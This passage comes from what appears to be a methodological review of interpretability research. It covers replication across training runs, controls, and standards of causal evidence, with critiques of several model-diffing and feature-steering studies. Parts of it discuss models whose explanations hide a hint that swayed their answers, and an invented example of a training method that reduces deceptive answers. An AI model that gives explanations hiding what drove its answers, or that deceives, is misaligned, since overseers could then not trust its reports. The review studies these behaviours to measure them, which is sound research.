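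All five GRPO runs fell within the band. Chen and colleagues call this a non-detection and don't conclude that reinforcement learning left the graph unchanged.

One reason is that this band is wider than a true rerun band. The runs trained for between 100 and 300 steps, and one used a different reward, so the distances between them reflect more than differences in seed. A wider band makes an effect easier to miss. A change common to every run could also go unnoticed. If all five runs replaced the same 12 edges, each would move about 0.002 further from the base, and that shift could easily fit inside the band.

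To show that an effect is absent or negligible, researchers need an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference they would consider negligible, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Chen and colleagues had preregistered such an analysis for four runs at step 300, but one run did not reach that step, so they made no claim of equivalence.

The GRPO model did learn its task. Its accuracy on 100 new function-calling problems rose from 53 to about 89 percent, with a 95% interval for the gain of 21 to 50 points. Supervised fine-tuning moved the graph much further but raised accuracy by only 11 points, with an interval that included zero. These results don't establish that reinforcement learning can change behaviour with little internal change, because the accuracy comes from function-calling problems and the graphs come from general text.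 When Chen and colleagues built graphs from function-calling prompts instead, the distances between runs varied about 25 times as much and even supervised fine-tuning no longer stood out, so that test was too noisy to settle the question.

### Readings that failed a control

Several other conclusions lost their apparent support when Chen and colleagues added the right comparison. In the GRPO model's graph, the most connected 1 percent of active layer-22 features received 42.9 percent of the total connection strength. Shuffling the strengths among the edges of the base graph gave an average of 33.0 percent. A researcher who had only the GRPO model might have reported a concentration about 20 standard deviations above chance and credited it to reinforcement learning.

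Shuffling tests whether a graph is more concentrated than chance, but it can't show where the concentration came from. Chen and colleagues instead use a matched-base control. They take the same measurement on the base model, with the same autoencoder and texts, and attribute only the change to training. The base model's figure was 42.7 percent, and the change after training was 0.2 percentage points.

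If reinforcement learning makes a model rely on fewer features, the average number of active features should fall. This average could not change in the Qwen models, because a TopK autoencoder always keeps the same number of features active. It was exactly 50.0 in every Qwen model, which is not evidence for or against an effect. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, where the autoencoder lets the number vary, the average was 185 in the base version and 199 in the instruction-tuned version.

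An earlier draft of the paper also reported that concentration increased with model size, from 51.1 percent in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 84.0 percent in one with 8 billion. The 51.1 percent figure actually came from a much smaller model. It also counted only active features, whereas the 84.0 percent figure was the share going to the top 1 percent of the whole dictionary. Measured against the whole dictionary in both models, concentration rose from 71.1 to 84.0 percent, but the larger model's dictionary was twice as wide, so its top 1 percent contained 655 features instead of 328. When only active features were counted in both models, concentration fell from 42.7 to 35.2 percent.

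Chen and colleagues withdrew their claim that DPO had an effect that grew with training after finding that the result depended on the type of GPU. In the first version of their analysis, the number of runs outside the band rose from none at 12 steps to two at 29 and four at 60. However, the base graph and the run graphs came from different types of GPU. Rebuilding a graph on the same type reproduced it exactly, but changing the type moved it by about as much as a training rerun. With every graph built on one type, the counts became three, one and three. The model's weights were identical across GPUs, so only the measurement had changed. Liu and Chen's hidden-pathway detectors, by contrast, changed with the GPU because that experiment involved optimisation.

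Rounding caused a further error. A draft reported a z-score of −30.7 for a second measure of similarity, but the values were stored to only four decimal places. The standard deviation between runs was smaller than the last place, so the large z-score came from dividing by a rounding error. Chen and colleagues now calculate a z-score only if the standard deviation exceeds the precision of the stored values.

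The displacement from supervised fine-tuning passed these checks. It also appeared with a randomly generated dictionary, so it isn't evidence about the features the autoencoder learned.

### Whether the mechanism changed

In the original graphs, 138 edges were present in the base model and in all the GRPO runs but missing after supervised fine-tuning. Of these, 86 led to a single layer-22 feature that responds to numbers, spaces and formatting. That feature receives only about a fifth of all edges, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though those graphs came from several types of GPU. The features at the other end of the weakened edges respond largely to boilerplate and function words, so the model may have learned to give boilerplate less weight.

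Chen and colleagues removed the boilerplate features from layer 14 and measured the response of the formatting feature. Its activity rose by 4.9 percent in the base model and 5.7 percent in the fine-tuned one. After fine-tuning, the features were less likely to be active together, but the boilerplate features' causal influence on the formatting feature was no smaller in this test.

They then preregistered a broader test. They identified the layer-14 features with edges only in the supervised model's graph and those with edges only in the base model's graph. On 4,816 new passages, they replaced each group's values with values from another passage and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They did this in both models. If Δ(M, F) is the change in model M after disturbing features F, the key quantity is

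J = [Δ(tuned, tuned-only) − Δ(tuned, base-only)] − [Δ(base, tuned-only) − Δ(base, base-only)]

A positive J would mean that the tuned-only features matter more, relative to the base-only ones, in the tuned model, whose graph they came from, than in the base model. The effects of features that matter equally in both models cancel out. J could be interpreted only if each group also had a larger effect in its own model than random features that were active about as often.

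| Edges in each graph | Tuned-only features, relative to random | Base-only features, relative to random | J (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 times | 0.3 times | Not interpreted |
| 5,000 | 22 times | 2.0 times | −0.027 (−0.033 to −0.022) |
| 10,000 | 12 times | 7.9 times | −0.016 (−0.022 to −0.011) |

The tuned-only features clearly matter to the model's output, although these ratios are of averages, which a few passages can dominate. The ratio of medians with 10,000 edges was 3.5. J was negative at both sizes where it could be interpreted, so the tuned-only features mattered slightly less, relative to the base-only features, in the fine-tuned model than in the base model. With 2,000 edges, the base-only features did worse than random ones and failed the condition for interpreting J.

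The reversal is small, about 5 percent of the effect of disturbing the tuned-only features in the tuned model. Its confidence intervals cover variation between passages, not between training runs. The main test used one supervised run, and a second run met the condition only with 10,000 edges, where J was again negative. The results don't establish that fine-tuning reliably makes these features less important, but they also don't support the claim that it made them more important. Chen and colleagues claim a displacement, not a changed mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections can do the same job, which is another reason for this caution.

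### One main model and small recipes

The full set of tests covers one model with 1.7 billion parameters, one supervised dataset and one collection of general text. The Llama replication extends only the supervised result. The reinforcement learning was short and rewarded only correct function calls, so the failure to detect an effect is weak evidence about the long training runs that produce strong mathematical reasoning.

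Chen and colleagues also measured Tulu 3, a public series of models that takes Llama-3.1-8B through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning at a much larger scale. Supervised fine-tuning moved the graph by 0.331, and DPO moved it by a further 0.204. Two versions of the reinforcement learning stage moved it by 0.042 and 0.094, and those two versions were 0.097 apart. The order of these effects is similar to that in the small experiments, but there is only one model for each of the first two stages. The two final models used different algorithms, so they are not true reruns, and even a pair of true reruns could not give a p-value below 1/3.

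### Other model-diffing papers

Developers rarely release reruns, so most researchers who compare public models have none to measure against. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied two pairs of public models, each with a base model and a reasoning model. They trained a small additional network to reproduce the difference between the two models' computations in the blocks that process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. In the smaller pair, they traced the use of "wait" and similar words to about 5,600 of the added network's 229,000 features. Removing these features cut "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 uses per 1,000 tokens and roughly halved the length of the answers. Changing 50,000 random features had less effect.

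That is good evidence about how this reasoning model hesitates, but showing that reasoning training generally produces hesitation this way would require reruns. Hu and colleagues report 95% intervals for their benchmark results, but these don't cover variation between training runs.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two Qwen models and one Llama model on the same mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. They compared the models using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that represent several models with one shared set of features. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning produced few. They wrote that the differences could be "attributed solely" to the type of training.

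They repeated the AIME test ten times per model but report no repeated training runs. The same pattern appeared in three base models, which is some evidence that it isn't an accident of one seed, and it agrees with the order Chen and colleagues found. But even setting training noise aside, "solely" is too strong, because the supervised recipe in the Qwen experiments used a learning rate 50 times as high and worked solutions from a larger model.

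Shi and colleagues also found that the 50 features most specific to the reinforcement learning model changed almost completely between successive checkpoints, which they took as a sign of continuing reorganisation. But because few features were strongly specific, many near the top of the ranking may be almost tied, and small disturbances could reorder them. The team also trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, which could add noise. Comparing two runs at the same step would show how much turnover to expect without further training.

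Shi and colleagues' causal test has a different weakness. It used only questions that the reinforcement learning model answered correctly and the base model answered incorrectly. Disabling a shared set of features made the reinforcement learning model fail on 14 to 46 percent of these questions, and amplifying the same features made the base model succeed on 12 to 56 percent. But the reinforcement learning model could only get worse on these questions and the base model could only improve, so any intervention that changes answers would seem to work. The paper doesn't report the same interventions on random features, which would show how much of the change comes from the selection.

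In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) relied on many models instead of reruns, studying 33 that were fine-tuned on narrow subjects such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. For each model, they averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens of unrelated web text. Adding this average difference to the model's activations made it write text that resembled its fine-tuning data. An AI agent with access to these results identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91 percent of the models. An agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times, did so in 39 percent.

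The agent made five attempts at each model, but these measure the agent's consistency, not variation between training runs. The 33 models serve as replications for the general claim that narrow training leaves readable traces, although 20 of them share the same five sets of false facts. A claim about the exact trace that one dataset leaves would still need repeated training runs with different seeds. Minder and colleagues also found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace. Chen and colleagues' 900 function-calling examples are a narrow dataset too, and they acknowledge that the displacement they measured may be a trace of this kind. If so, supervised fine-tuning on more varied data might move the graph much less.

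## Evidence for a claim about how training changed a model

Chen and colleagues showed that supervised fine-tuning changes a model's co-activation graph, but did not claim that it changes how the model works. Papers about training often conflate such claims. It helps to separate five of them because each needs a different unit of replication (what a researcher must repeat), null model and measure of effect size.

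| Claim | Unit of replication | Null model | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint scores higher | Question | An equally good model, so that each disagreement is a coin toss | Difference in points on the same questions |
| This recipe scores higher | Training run | Runs that lack only the ingredient under test | Difference between average scores, next to the spread between runs |
| The recipe changes an internal measure | Training run | The same control runs, measured with the same tools | Change beyond the change in the control runs |
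| The internal change causes the behaviour | Training run, with many prompts in each | Equally large edits to unrelated features | Share of the behavioural change that disappears when researchers reverse the internal one |
| The unmodified model uses this mechanism | Matched pair of prompts for one model, training run for a recipe | The same swap between prompts that don't differ in the relevant way | Share of the natural difference in behaviour that depends on the mechanism |

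The claims follow only a rough order. For example, Hu and colleagues had good causal evidence about the features behind "wait" in one reasoning model without repeated training runs.

The last two claims are the easiest to confuse because an edit can work through a pathway that the unedited model doesn't use, as in Makelov and colleagues' counterexample.

### The same curve without the same features

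In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model finished the couplet with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the team suppressed those features and injected one for "green", the last word changed only if they made the edit at the line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70 percent of the time.

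*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) repeated the experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It used features from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders, and tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. All seven graphs had a single spike, but it was at the end of the prompt, right before the rhyming word (in one case, one token earlier). Edits at the line break had no effect on the rhyme.

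The size of the effect also varied widely. In two combinations, the probability of the injected word reached 0.48 and 0.85. In the other five it stayed below 0.01, although in one of them it rose by a factor of 33,860. A ratio is a poor measure of effect size when the starting probability is close to zero.

Random features also had their largest effect at the end of the prompt, though they never raised the probability of their favoured word above 0.003. An edit there acts directly on the next word, so the position of the spike is weak evidence of planning. Jacopin also searched the line break for features that directly promote a word with the coming rhyme. These were rarer there than in the middle of lines in four combinations and more common in three, by at most 0.07 percentage points. The search could miss a plan stored in another form.

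These prompts left out only the last word, which gave the models little to plan, so Jacopin also had them write the whole final line after an edit at the line break. In one Gemma setup, the edit injected "around" into poems that called for other rhymes, such as "about". The model began 703 of the 720 lines with "around". Jacopin's preregistered measure counted a line as redirected if its last word was "around" or rhymed with it.

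| Lines counted as redirected | Without the edit | With the edit | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lines ending in "around" or a rhyme for it | 21 | 38 | 0.03 |
| The same, unless the last word is "around" itself | 17 | 23 | 0.42 |
| The same, unless "around" appears before the last word | 20 | 4 | 0.001 |

The apparent success on the registered measure came largely from lines that repeated the injected word. When Jacopin also excluded lines where "around" appeared earlier, the effect changed sign.

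That reversal is partly an artefact of the recount. Nearly every edited line begins with "around", so the strictest rule excludes almost all of the edited lines and hardly any of the others. Only 17 edited lines didn't contain the word, far too few to detect a fall from a base rate of about 2 percent. Excluding only lines that end in "around" keeps the two groups comparable, and that count shows no clear effect in either direction. The p-values also assume that the 720 lines are independent, although they come from only four prompts. Jacopin labels the recount exploratory. The effect is far from 70 percent by any of these counts.

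Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma that did not use features. He replaced the model's entire internal state at the line break with its state from a nearly identical poem that called for a different rhyme. Gemma's new line used the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement (p = 0.12). The test was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4 percent.

Jacopin doesn't claim to have refuted the original finding. Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger than these models, and Hanna and Ameisen reported that planning gets stronger with scale. But the single sharp spike appeared in models with no detectable plan at the line break, so a replication that reported only the spike could have been mistaken for a confirmation of planning.

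### Steering a feature and using it

Even when an edit works as predicted, its size matters. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied two features that earlier work had linked to whether Gemma recognises a name. One is more active for unknown names, and steering with it makes the model decline to answer.

Che and Li reproduced this effect. Steering from the name to the end of the prompt raised the share of questions the model declined from 33 to 79 percent. They then edited only the last token of the name. Setting the feature to the value that steering had produced, which was higher than any value it took naturally, raised the share by 12.0 points. Setting it near the top of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2. (The comparison to make is between 12.0 and 1.5, because the 46-point rise came from editing more tokens.)

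To test whether the model uses a feature, they swapped its natural values between matched questions. Let Y(q, z) be the rate of declining on questions q when the feature has value z, and let D be the natural difference in that rate between unknown and known names. Then

installed share = [Y(known, z_unknown) − Y(known, z_known)]/D

removed share = [Y(unknown, z_unknown) − Y(unknown, z_known)]/D

The installed share measures how far the feature's natural value is enough to produce the behaviour, and the removed share measures how far the behaviour depends on that value. In a third test, Che and Li made an edit earlier in the network that changed both the feature and the behaviour. They then restored only the feature and measured how much of the behaviour came back.

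| What they swapped | Installed | Removed | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for matching verbs to subjects, in a small Pythia model | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Known–unknown direction in Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Known–unknown direction in Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-name feature in Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-name feature in Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |

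(The two directions are differences between average activations for known and unknown names.)

The grammar result is a positive control because it confirms that these tests can detect a mechanism. The tests did not detect use of either name feature, but these results are fairly imprecise. The natural difference was 41 answers in 148 pairs, so shares of 0.12 and 0.20 correspond to about five and eight answers. All four intervals included zero, but they are also consistent with modest use of the features.

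There is better evidence against the idea that the known-name feature makes the model more accurate when a question uses a common name instead of a rare alias. Across 500 pairs of prompts, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's full state at the name from the common-name prompt to the alias prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed it by −0.2 points (interval −2.0 to 1.6).

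The results for the two directions show why one kind of test is not enough. In Llama, installing the direction's value reproduced almost the whole behaviour, but removing it changed little, perhaps because other components compensated. In Gemma, removal had the larger effect. Che and Li allow for such compensation by measuring use as the larger of the removed and restored shares. The larger of two noisy estimates tends to be too high, so it is better to report both.

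The restored share also depends on the editing method. It fell from 0.88 to 0.56 when Che and Li wrote the same grammar features into the model with a method that matched the requested values more closely. The two methods disturbed the rest of the activation differently.

### Proposals for better evidence

Several recent proposals try to keep claims within what this kind of evidence supports. The easiest change is to the wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims into three levels. Observations support "correlates with" or "can be decoded from". Interventions support "causally affects" or "is sufficient for". Stronger phrases, such as "the model computes X here" or "this is the circuit", imply that nothing else does the job or that a particular answer would have been different without the component. The paper reserves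 these for counterfactual evidence, which is about what would have happened in the same case if something had been different.

Joshi and colleagues used a language model to classify 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that 53.5 percent used wording above the level of the evidence, with an interval from 44 to 63 percent. That interval doesn't include disagreement between classifiers, and seven models applying the same written rules gave rates from 34 to 66 percent. The rules put the contested word "encodes" at the highest level, but the paper's checklist for authors puts it at the lowest. The finding concerns how readers could interpret the wording, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't estimate how many results are wrong.

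A carefully worded claim can still leave out the assumptions it depends on. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) want authors to list the assumptions that connect an experiment to its causal conclusion, as economists do. For a patching experiment, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. Authors would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy behind it. In the main text, they would number the assumptions, describe a test of each or a result that would disprove it, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

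None of the ten papers that Lin and Liu audited had a section on such assumptions. Eight used a validation score, such as a circuit's faithfulness, at least partly in place of an argument that the score identifies the mechanism. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so these counts aren't estimates for the field. They also report no such section in 30 more papers, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details, so they couldn't have known what sections those papers contained.

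Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, goes beyond disclosure by requiring that each kind of evidence have a control designed to invalidate it and a condition for failure, fixed before the final test. The case study concerns models that explain their own answers. A one-sentence hint claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. Explanations mentioned the expert less than 2 percent of the time in two of the models and about 6 percent of the time in the third. Eftekharizadeh asked whether the computation behind the explanations still drew on the hint.

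| Evidence that looked favourable | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few components carried much of the hint's effect | Random components of the same kind and layer | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the required 2 |
| Activations copied from the answering stage changed the explanation stage | Activations from a prompt with a different hint | Almost the same effect (0.189, compared with 0.194) |
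| A direction identified which option the hint named, and erasing it had an effect | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels | In one Llama model, 61 to 76 percent of the same effect |

The scrambled-label control is particularly useful because the scrambled direction went through the same fitting procedure as the real one, so it also picked up whatever that procedure tends to find regardless of the hint. In that Llama model, the real direction clearly beat a random direction with the typical geometry of the model's activations, so a paper that used only random directions could have reported success.

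A fourth model passed one of the tests, in which Eftekharizadeh replaced the direction's value instead of erasing it. But the real edits were roughly three times as large as the edits in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other, because directions of equal length don't produce edits of equal size. The effect was also only about 0.05% of the effect of changing the hint itself. The rules limit how much of the effect a control may reproduce but set no minimum size for the effect, and a usable standard needs both.

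Failing a control leads only to the verdict "not established", because the model might use the hint in a way the test couldn't detect. Eftekharizadeh also held back a final set of questions until the end. In the fourth model, erasing the direction had a significant effect on the questions used to settle the design, but not on the final set.

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade evidence by strength. For a claim about a feature's role in a mechanism, they treat as weak evidence features that are active together, or edits without proper controls. A targeted edit with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. The evidence is stronger if the experiment also controls for reconstruction error and tests other pathways. Their table has separate rows for describing a feature, predicting with it and controlling behaviour, so the same experiment can be strong evidence for control but only moderate evidence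 for a mechanism.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, add that an explanation should correctly predict what happens on new inputs. They imagine a neuron that is active when a translation model chooses a masculine word for a doctor. If every doctor in the data is male, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male". Only the first reading suggests that the model infers gender from profession. Separating the two readings takes inputs that have one property without the other, because more data of the same kind would fit both.

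Under all these proposals, a successful edit is insufficient evidence of a natural mechanism, but they differ on what to do next. Lin and Liu would accept an untested assumption if researchers said what finding would count against it. Eftekharizadeh would withhold the causal claim until it passed a numerical test. Che and Li report each share with its interval and don't set a passing threshold.

They also differ over whether a component must be necessary to count as the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues want evidence that the model needs a component before anyone calls it the mechanism. Che and Li, like Lamsiyah and colleagues, point out that a model can use a component and still work without it if a backup takes over. A strict test of necessity would therefore reject some real mechanisms. Unless researchers have also tested for backups, it is better to claim that the model uses a component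 than that it needs it.

Most of the proposals concern a finished model. A claim about how training changed a model also needs a standard for the number of training runs, and none of the proposals sets one.

### A graded standard for an invented claim

The following example, including all its results, is invented. The claim is "Method M cuts deceptive answers by 3 points by weakening feature F." Models trained with a control recipe give deceptive answers to 12 percent of test questions, and models trained with M do so on 9 percent. The standard deviation between training seeds, estimated from pilot runs, is 2 points.

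The formula for training runs gives seven runs per recipe for 80 percent power, or eight after accounting for estimating the standard deviation from the runs themselves. With the Greek study's standard deviation of 4.4 points, the number of runs per recipe would be 34. The control recipe should have the same base model, questions, number of steps and hardware, and differ only in M's essential ingredient. If M is a reward for honesty, the control could assign the same rewards at random.

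The researchers test all sixteen models on the same 2,000 new questions. An observed cut of 3 points would have a 95% interval from 0.9 to 5.1 for new training runs tested on these questions. By the rule of thumb for paired comparisons, the choice of questions adds a standard error of up to about 0.7 points, which could widen the interval to roughly 0.4 to 5.6 for new questions of the same kind. If the questions come in groups, the interval widens further. The researchers also report refusals and accuracy, because a model can give fewer deceptive answers by answering less often.

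The researchers use separate pilot runs to choose feature F, and they keep the autoencoder that defines it fixed. They then measure F in all sixteen models and compare its change with the changes in other features that were initially about as active. If M weakens hundreds of those features equally, its effect is not specific to F. Comparing eight M runs with eight control runs also avoids the 1/(k + 1) limit.

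In each M-trained model, the researchers set feature F to its value in a control-trained model on the same question. If M works by weakening F, this should raise the rate of deceptive answers, and giving a control-trained model the weaker F should lower it. If the first edit raises the rate by 2.0 points and equally large edits to matched features raise it by 0.3, F accounts for about 1.7 of the 3 points by which M reduced deception. As a control, the researchers also shuffle which pilot runs count as M runs, repeat the whole search for F, and test the feature it picks. They report results in points as well as shares, because dividing by a noisy 3-point effect makes a share very unstable.

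To test whether each model uses F, they swap F's natural values within that model between matched questions that differ in whether the model deceives. They measure the installed, removed and restored shares, and disable any suspected backup components together with F. These tests and the edits need no more training runs because they reuse the sixteen trained models.

Before the main runs, the researchers preregister:

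- the two recipes, the number of runs and the treatment of failed runs
- the questions, the AI judge and its threshold for deception
- F, the layer, the size of the edits and the matched features
- one main outcome for behaviour and one for the edits
- the conditions for withdrawing the claim

One such condition could be that they drop the words "by weakening F" if the interval for the difference between F's effect and the effect of the matched edits includes zero. Anything else they notice in the sixteen models is exploratory, and significance tests on it need a correction for multiple comparisons.

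A team that does only part of this can still publish a useful result with narrower wording.

| Evidence, if the results are favourable | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| One run of each recipe, 2,000 questions | "This M-trained checkpoint gave 3 points fewer deceptive answers than this control checkpoint." |
| One run of each, plus the edits and their controls | "In this checkpoint, restoring F brings back about 2 of the 3 points." |
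| Eight runs of each | "M cuts deceptive answers by about 3 points in this base model." |
| Eight runs of each, with F measured in all of them | "M cuts deceptive answers and weakens F." |
| The same, plus the edits and their controls | "Restoring F undoes part of the cut." |
| The same, plus the tests of use | "M cuts deceptive answers partly by weakening F." |

Even the last wording includes "partly", because edits to F accounted for only 2 of the 3 points. A team with three runs of each recipe should report all six scores. If every M run beats every control run, a rank test gives p = 0.1, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

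### Costs and limits

The most obvious objection to a strict rule about reruns is cost. NeurIPS accepts the expense of computing as a reason to leave out error bars, and this is a serious concern for the largest models. Smaller models are not always a substitute, since the behaviour may appear only at scale. Jacopin's models, for example, may have been too small to plan a rhyme. A strict rule could therefore make evidence about the most important models the hardest to publish.

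Researchers can often save compute by repeating only the stage of training that the claim is about. For M, that means fine-tuning one base model sixteen times instead of training sixteen base models. Reruns on a small model can show whether a recipe gives erratic results, although the amount of variation may differ in a large model. Intervention tests need even less compute. Jacopin ran all the poetry experiments on a single consumer graphics card. A team with enough compute for only one large run can still make a claim about that checkpoint.

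Another objection is that researchers need freedom to explore. Nanda and colleagues, whose position Joshi and colleagues discuss, would judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. If an edit reliably reduces deception on such tasks, they could fairly question the need to prove first that the model normally uses the edited feature. Requiring that proof early could also discourage the exploratory work that finds features.

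That proof is relevant only when someone expects the edit to work beyond the tested tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practical task supports a wider claim only if it rules out explanations that would fail outside the task. They also say their checklist isn't meant to discourage exploratory work. Authors can label an analysis as exploratory and leave the causal claim to a confirmatory follow-up. Jacopin's recount is a good example because it shows both the registered result and the later analysis.

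Researchers can also game thresholds. A team can try several controls and report the easiest one, or pass a test of specificity with an effect too small to matter. Lin and Liu similarly worry that required sections on assumptions will become boilerplate. Even thresholds set in good faith can be badly designed. Jacopin had registered a limit of a tenfold increase for random features, but random edits often raised the probability of common words more than tenfold from a tiny starting point.

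A fixed wording for each level of evidence gives authors less reason to game the standard, because a paper that misses the top level can still make a weaker claim. Authors should report every estimate and interval, whether or not it passes, and register the controls along with the main test. Jacopin kept the failed limit in the paper, explained why it was unsuitable and added one based on absolute probability. For claims that affect the release of a model, a second team should choose some of the controls.

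The most fundamental objection is about the variables. The statistician David Freedman argued in 1991 that no statistical technique can replace close knowledge of how the data came about. His example of good practice was John Snow, who went from house to house in the 1850s to find out which company supplied the water to homes with cholera. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán has made the related argument that whether obesity causes death has no definite answer until someone specifies how a person's weight would change, because exercise and illness can produce the same weight loss with different effects on health. "Weakening feature F" is open to the same criticism, as Che and Li show with two ways of writing in the same feature values.

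The feature's name can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reproduced Anthropic's basic feature extraction and steering results in an open Llama model, but found it difficult to distinguish features on similar themes. The effect of steering also depended heavily on the layer, strength and context. If F responds to fiction as well as to deception, sixteen runs and a narrow interval would still support the wrong conclusion.

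More runs won't solve this problem, but researchers can check the variables directly. They can test F on cases that separate its supposed meaning from the alternatives, such as honest summaries of novels and deceptive business letters, and define the edit exactly, including its tokens, values and method. They can also have several people label a sample of answers without knowing which recipe produced them, and publish the instructions and labels. If the labelers often disagree with the AI judge, the paper should claim a fall in "answers the judge marked as deceptive" instead of a fall in deception.
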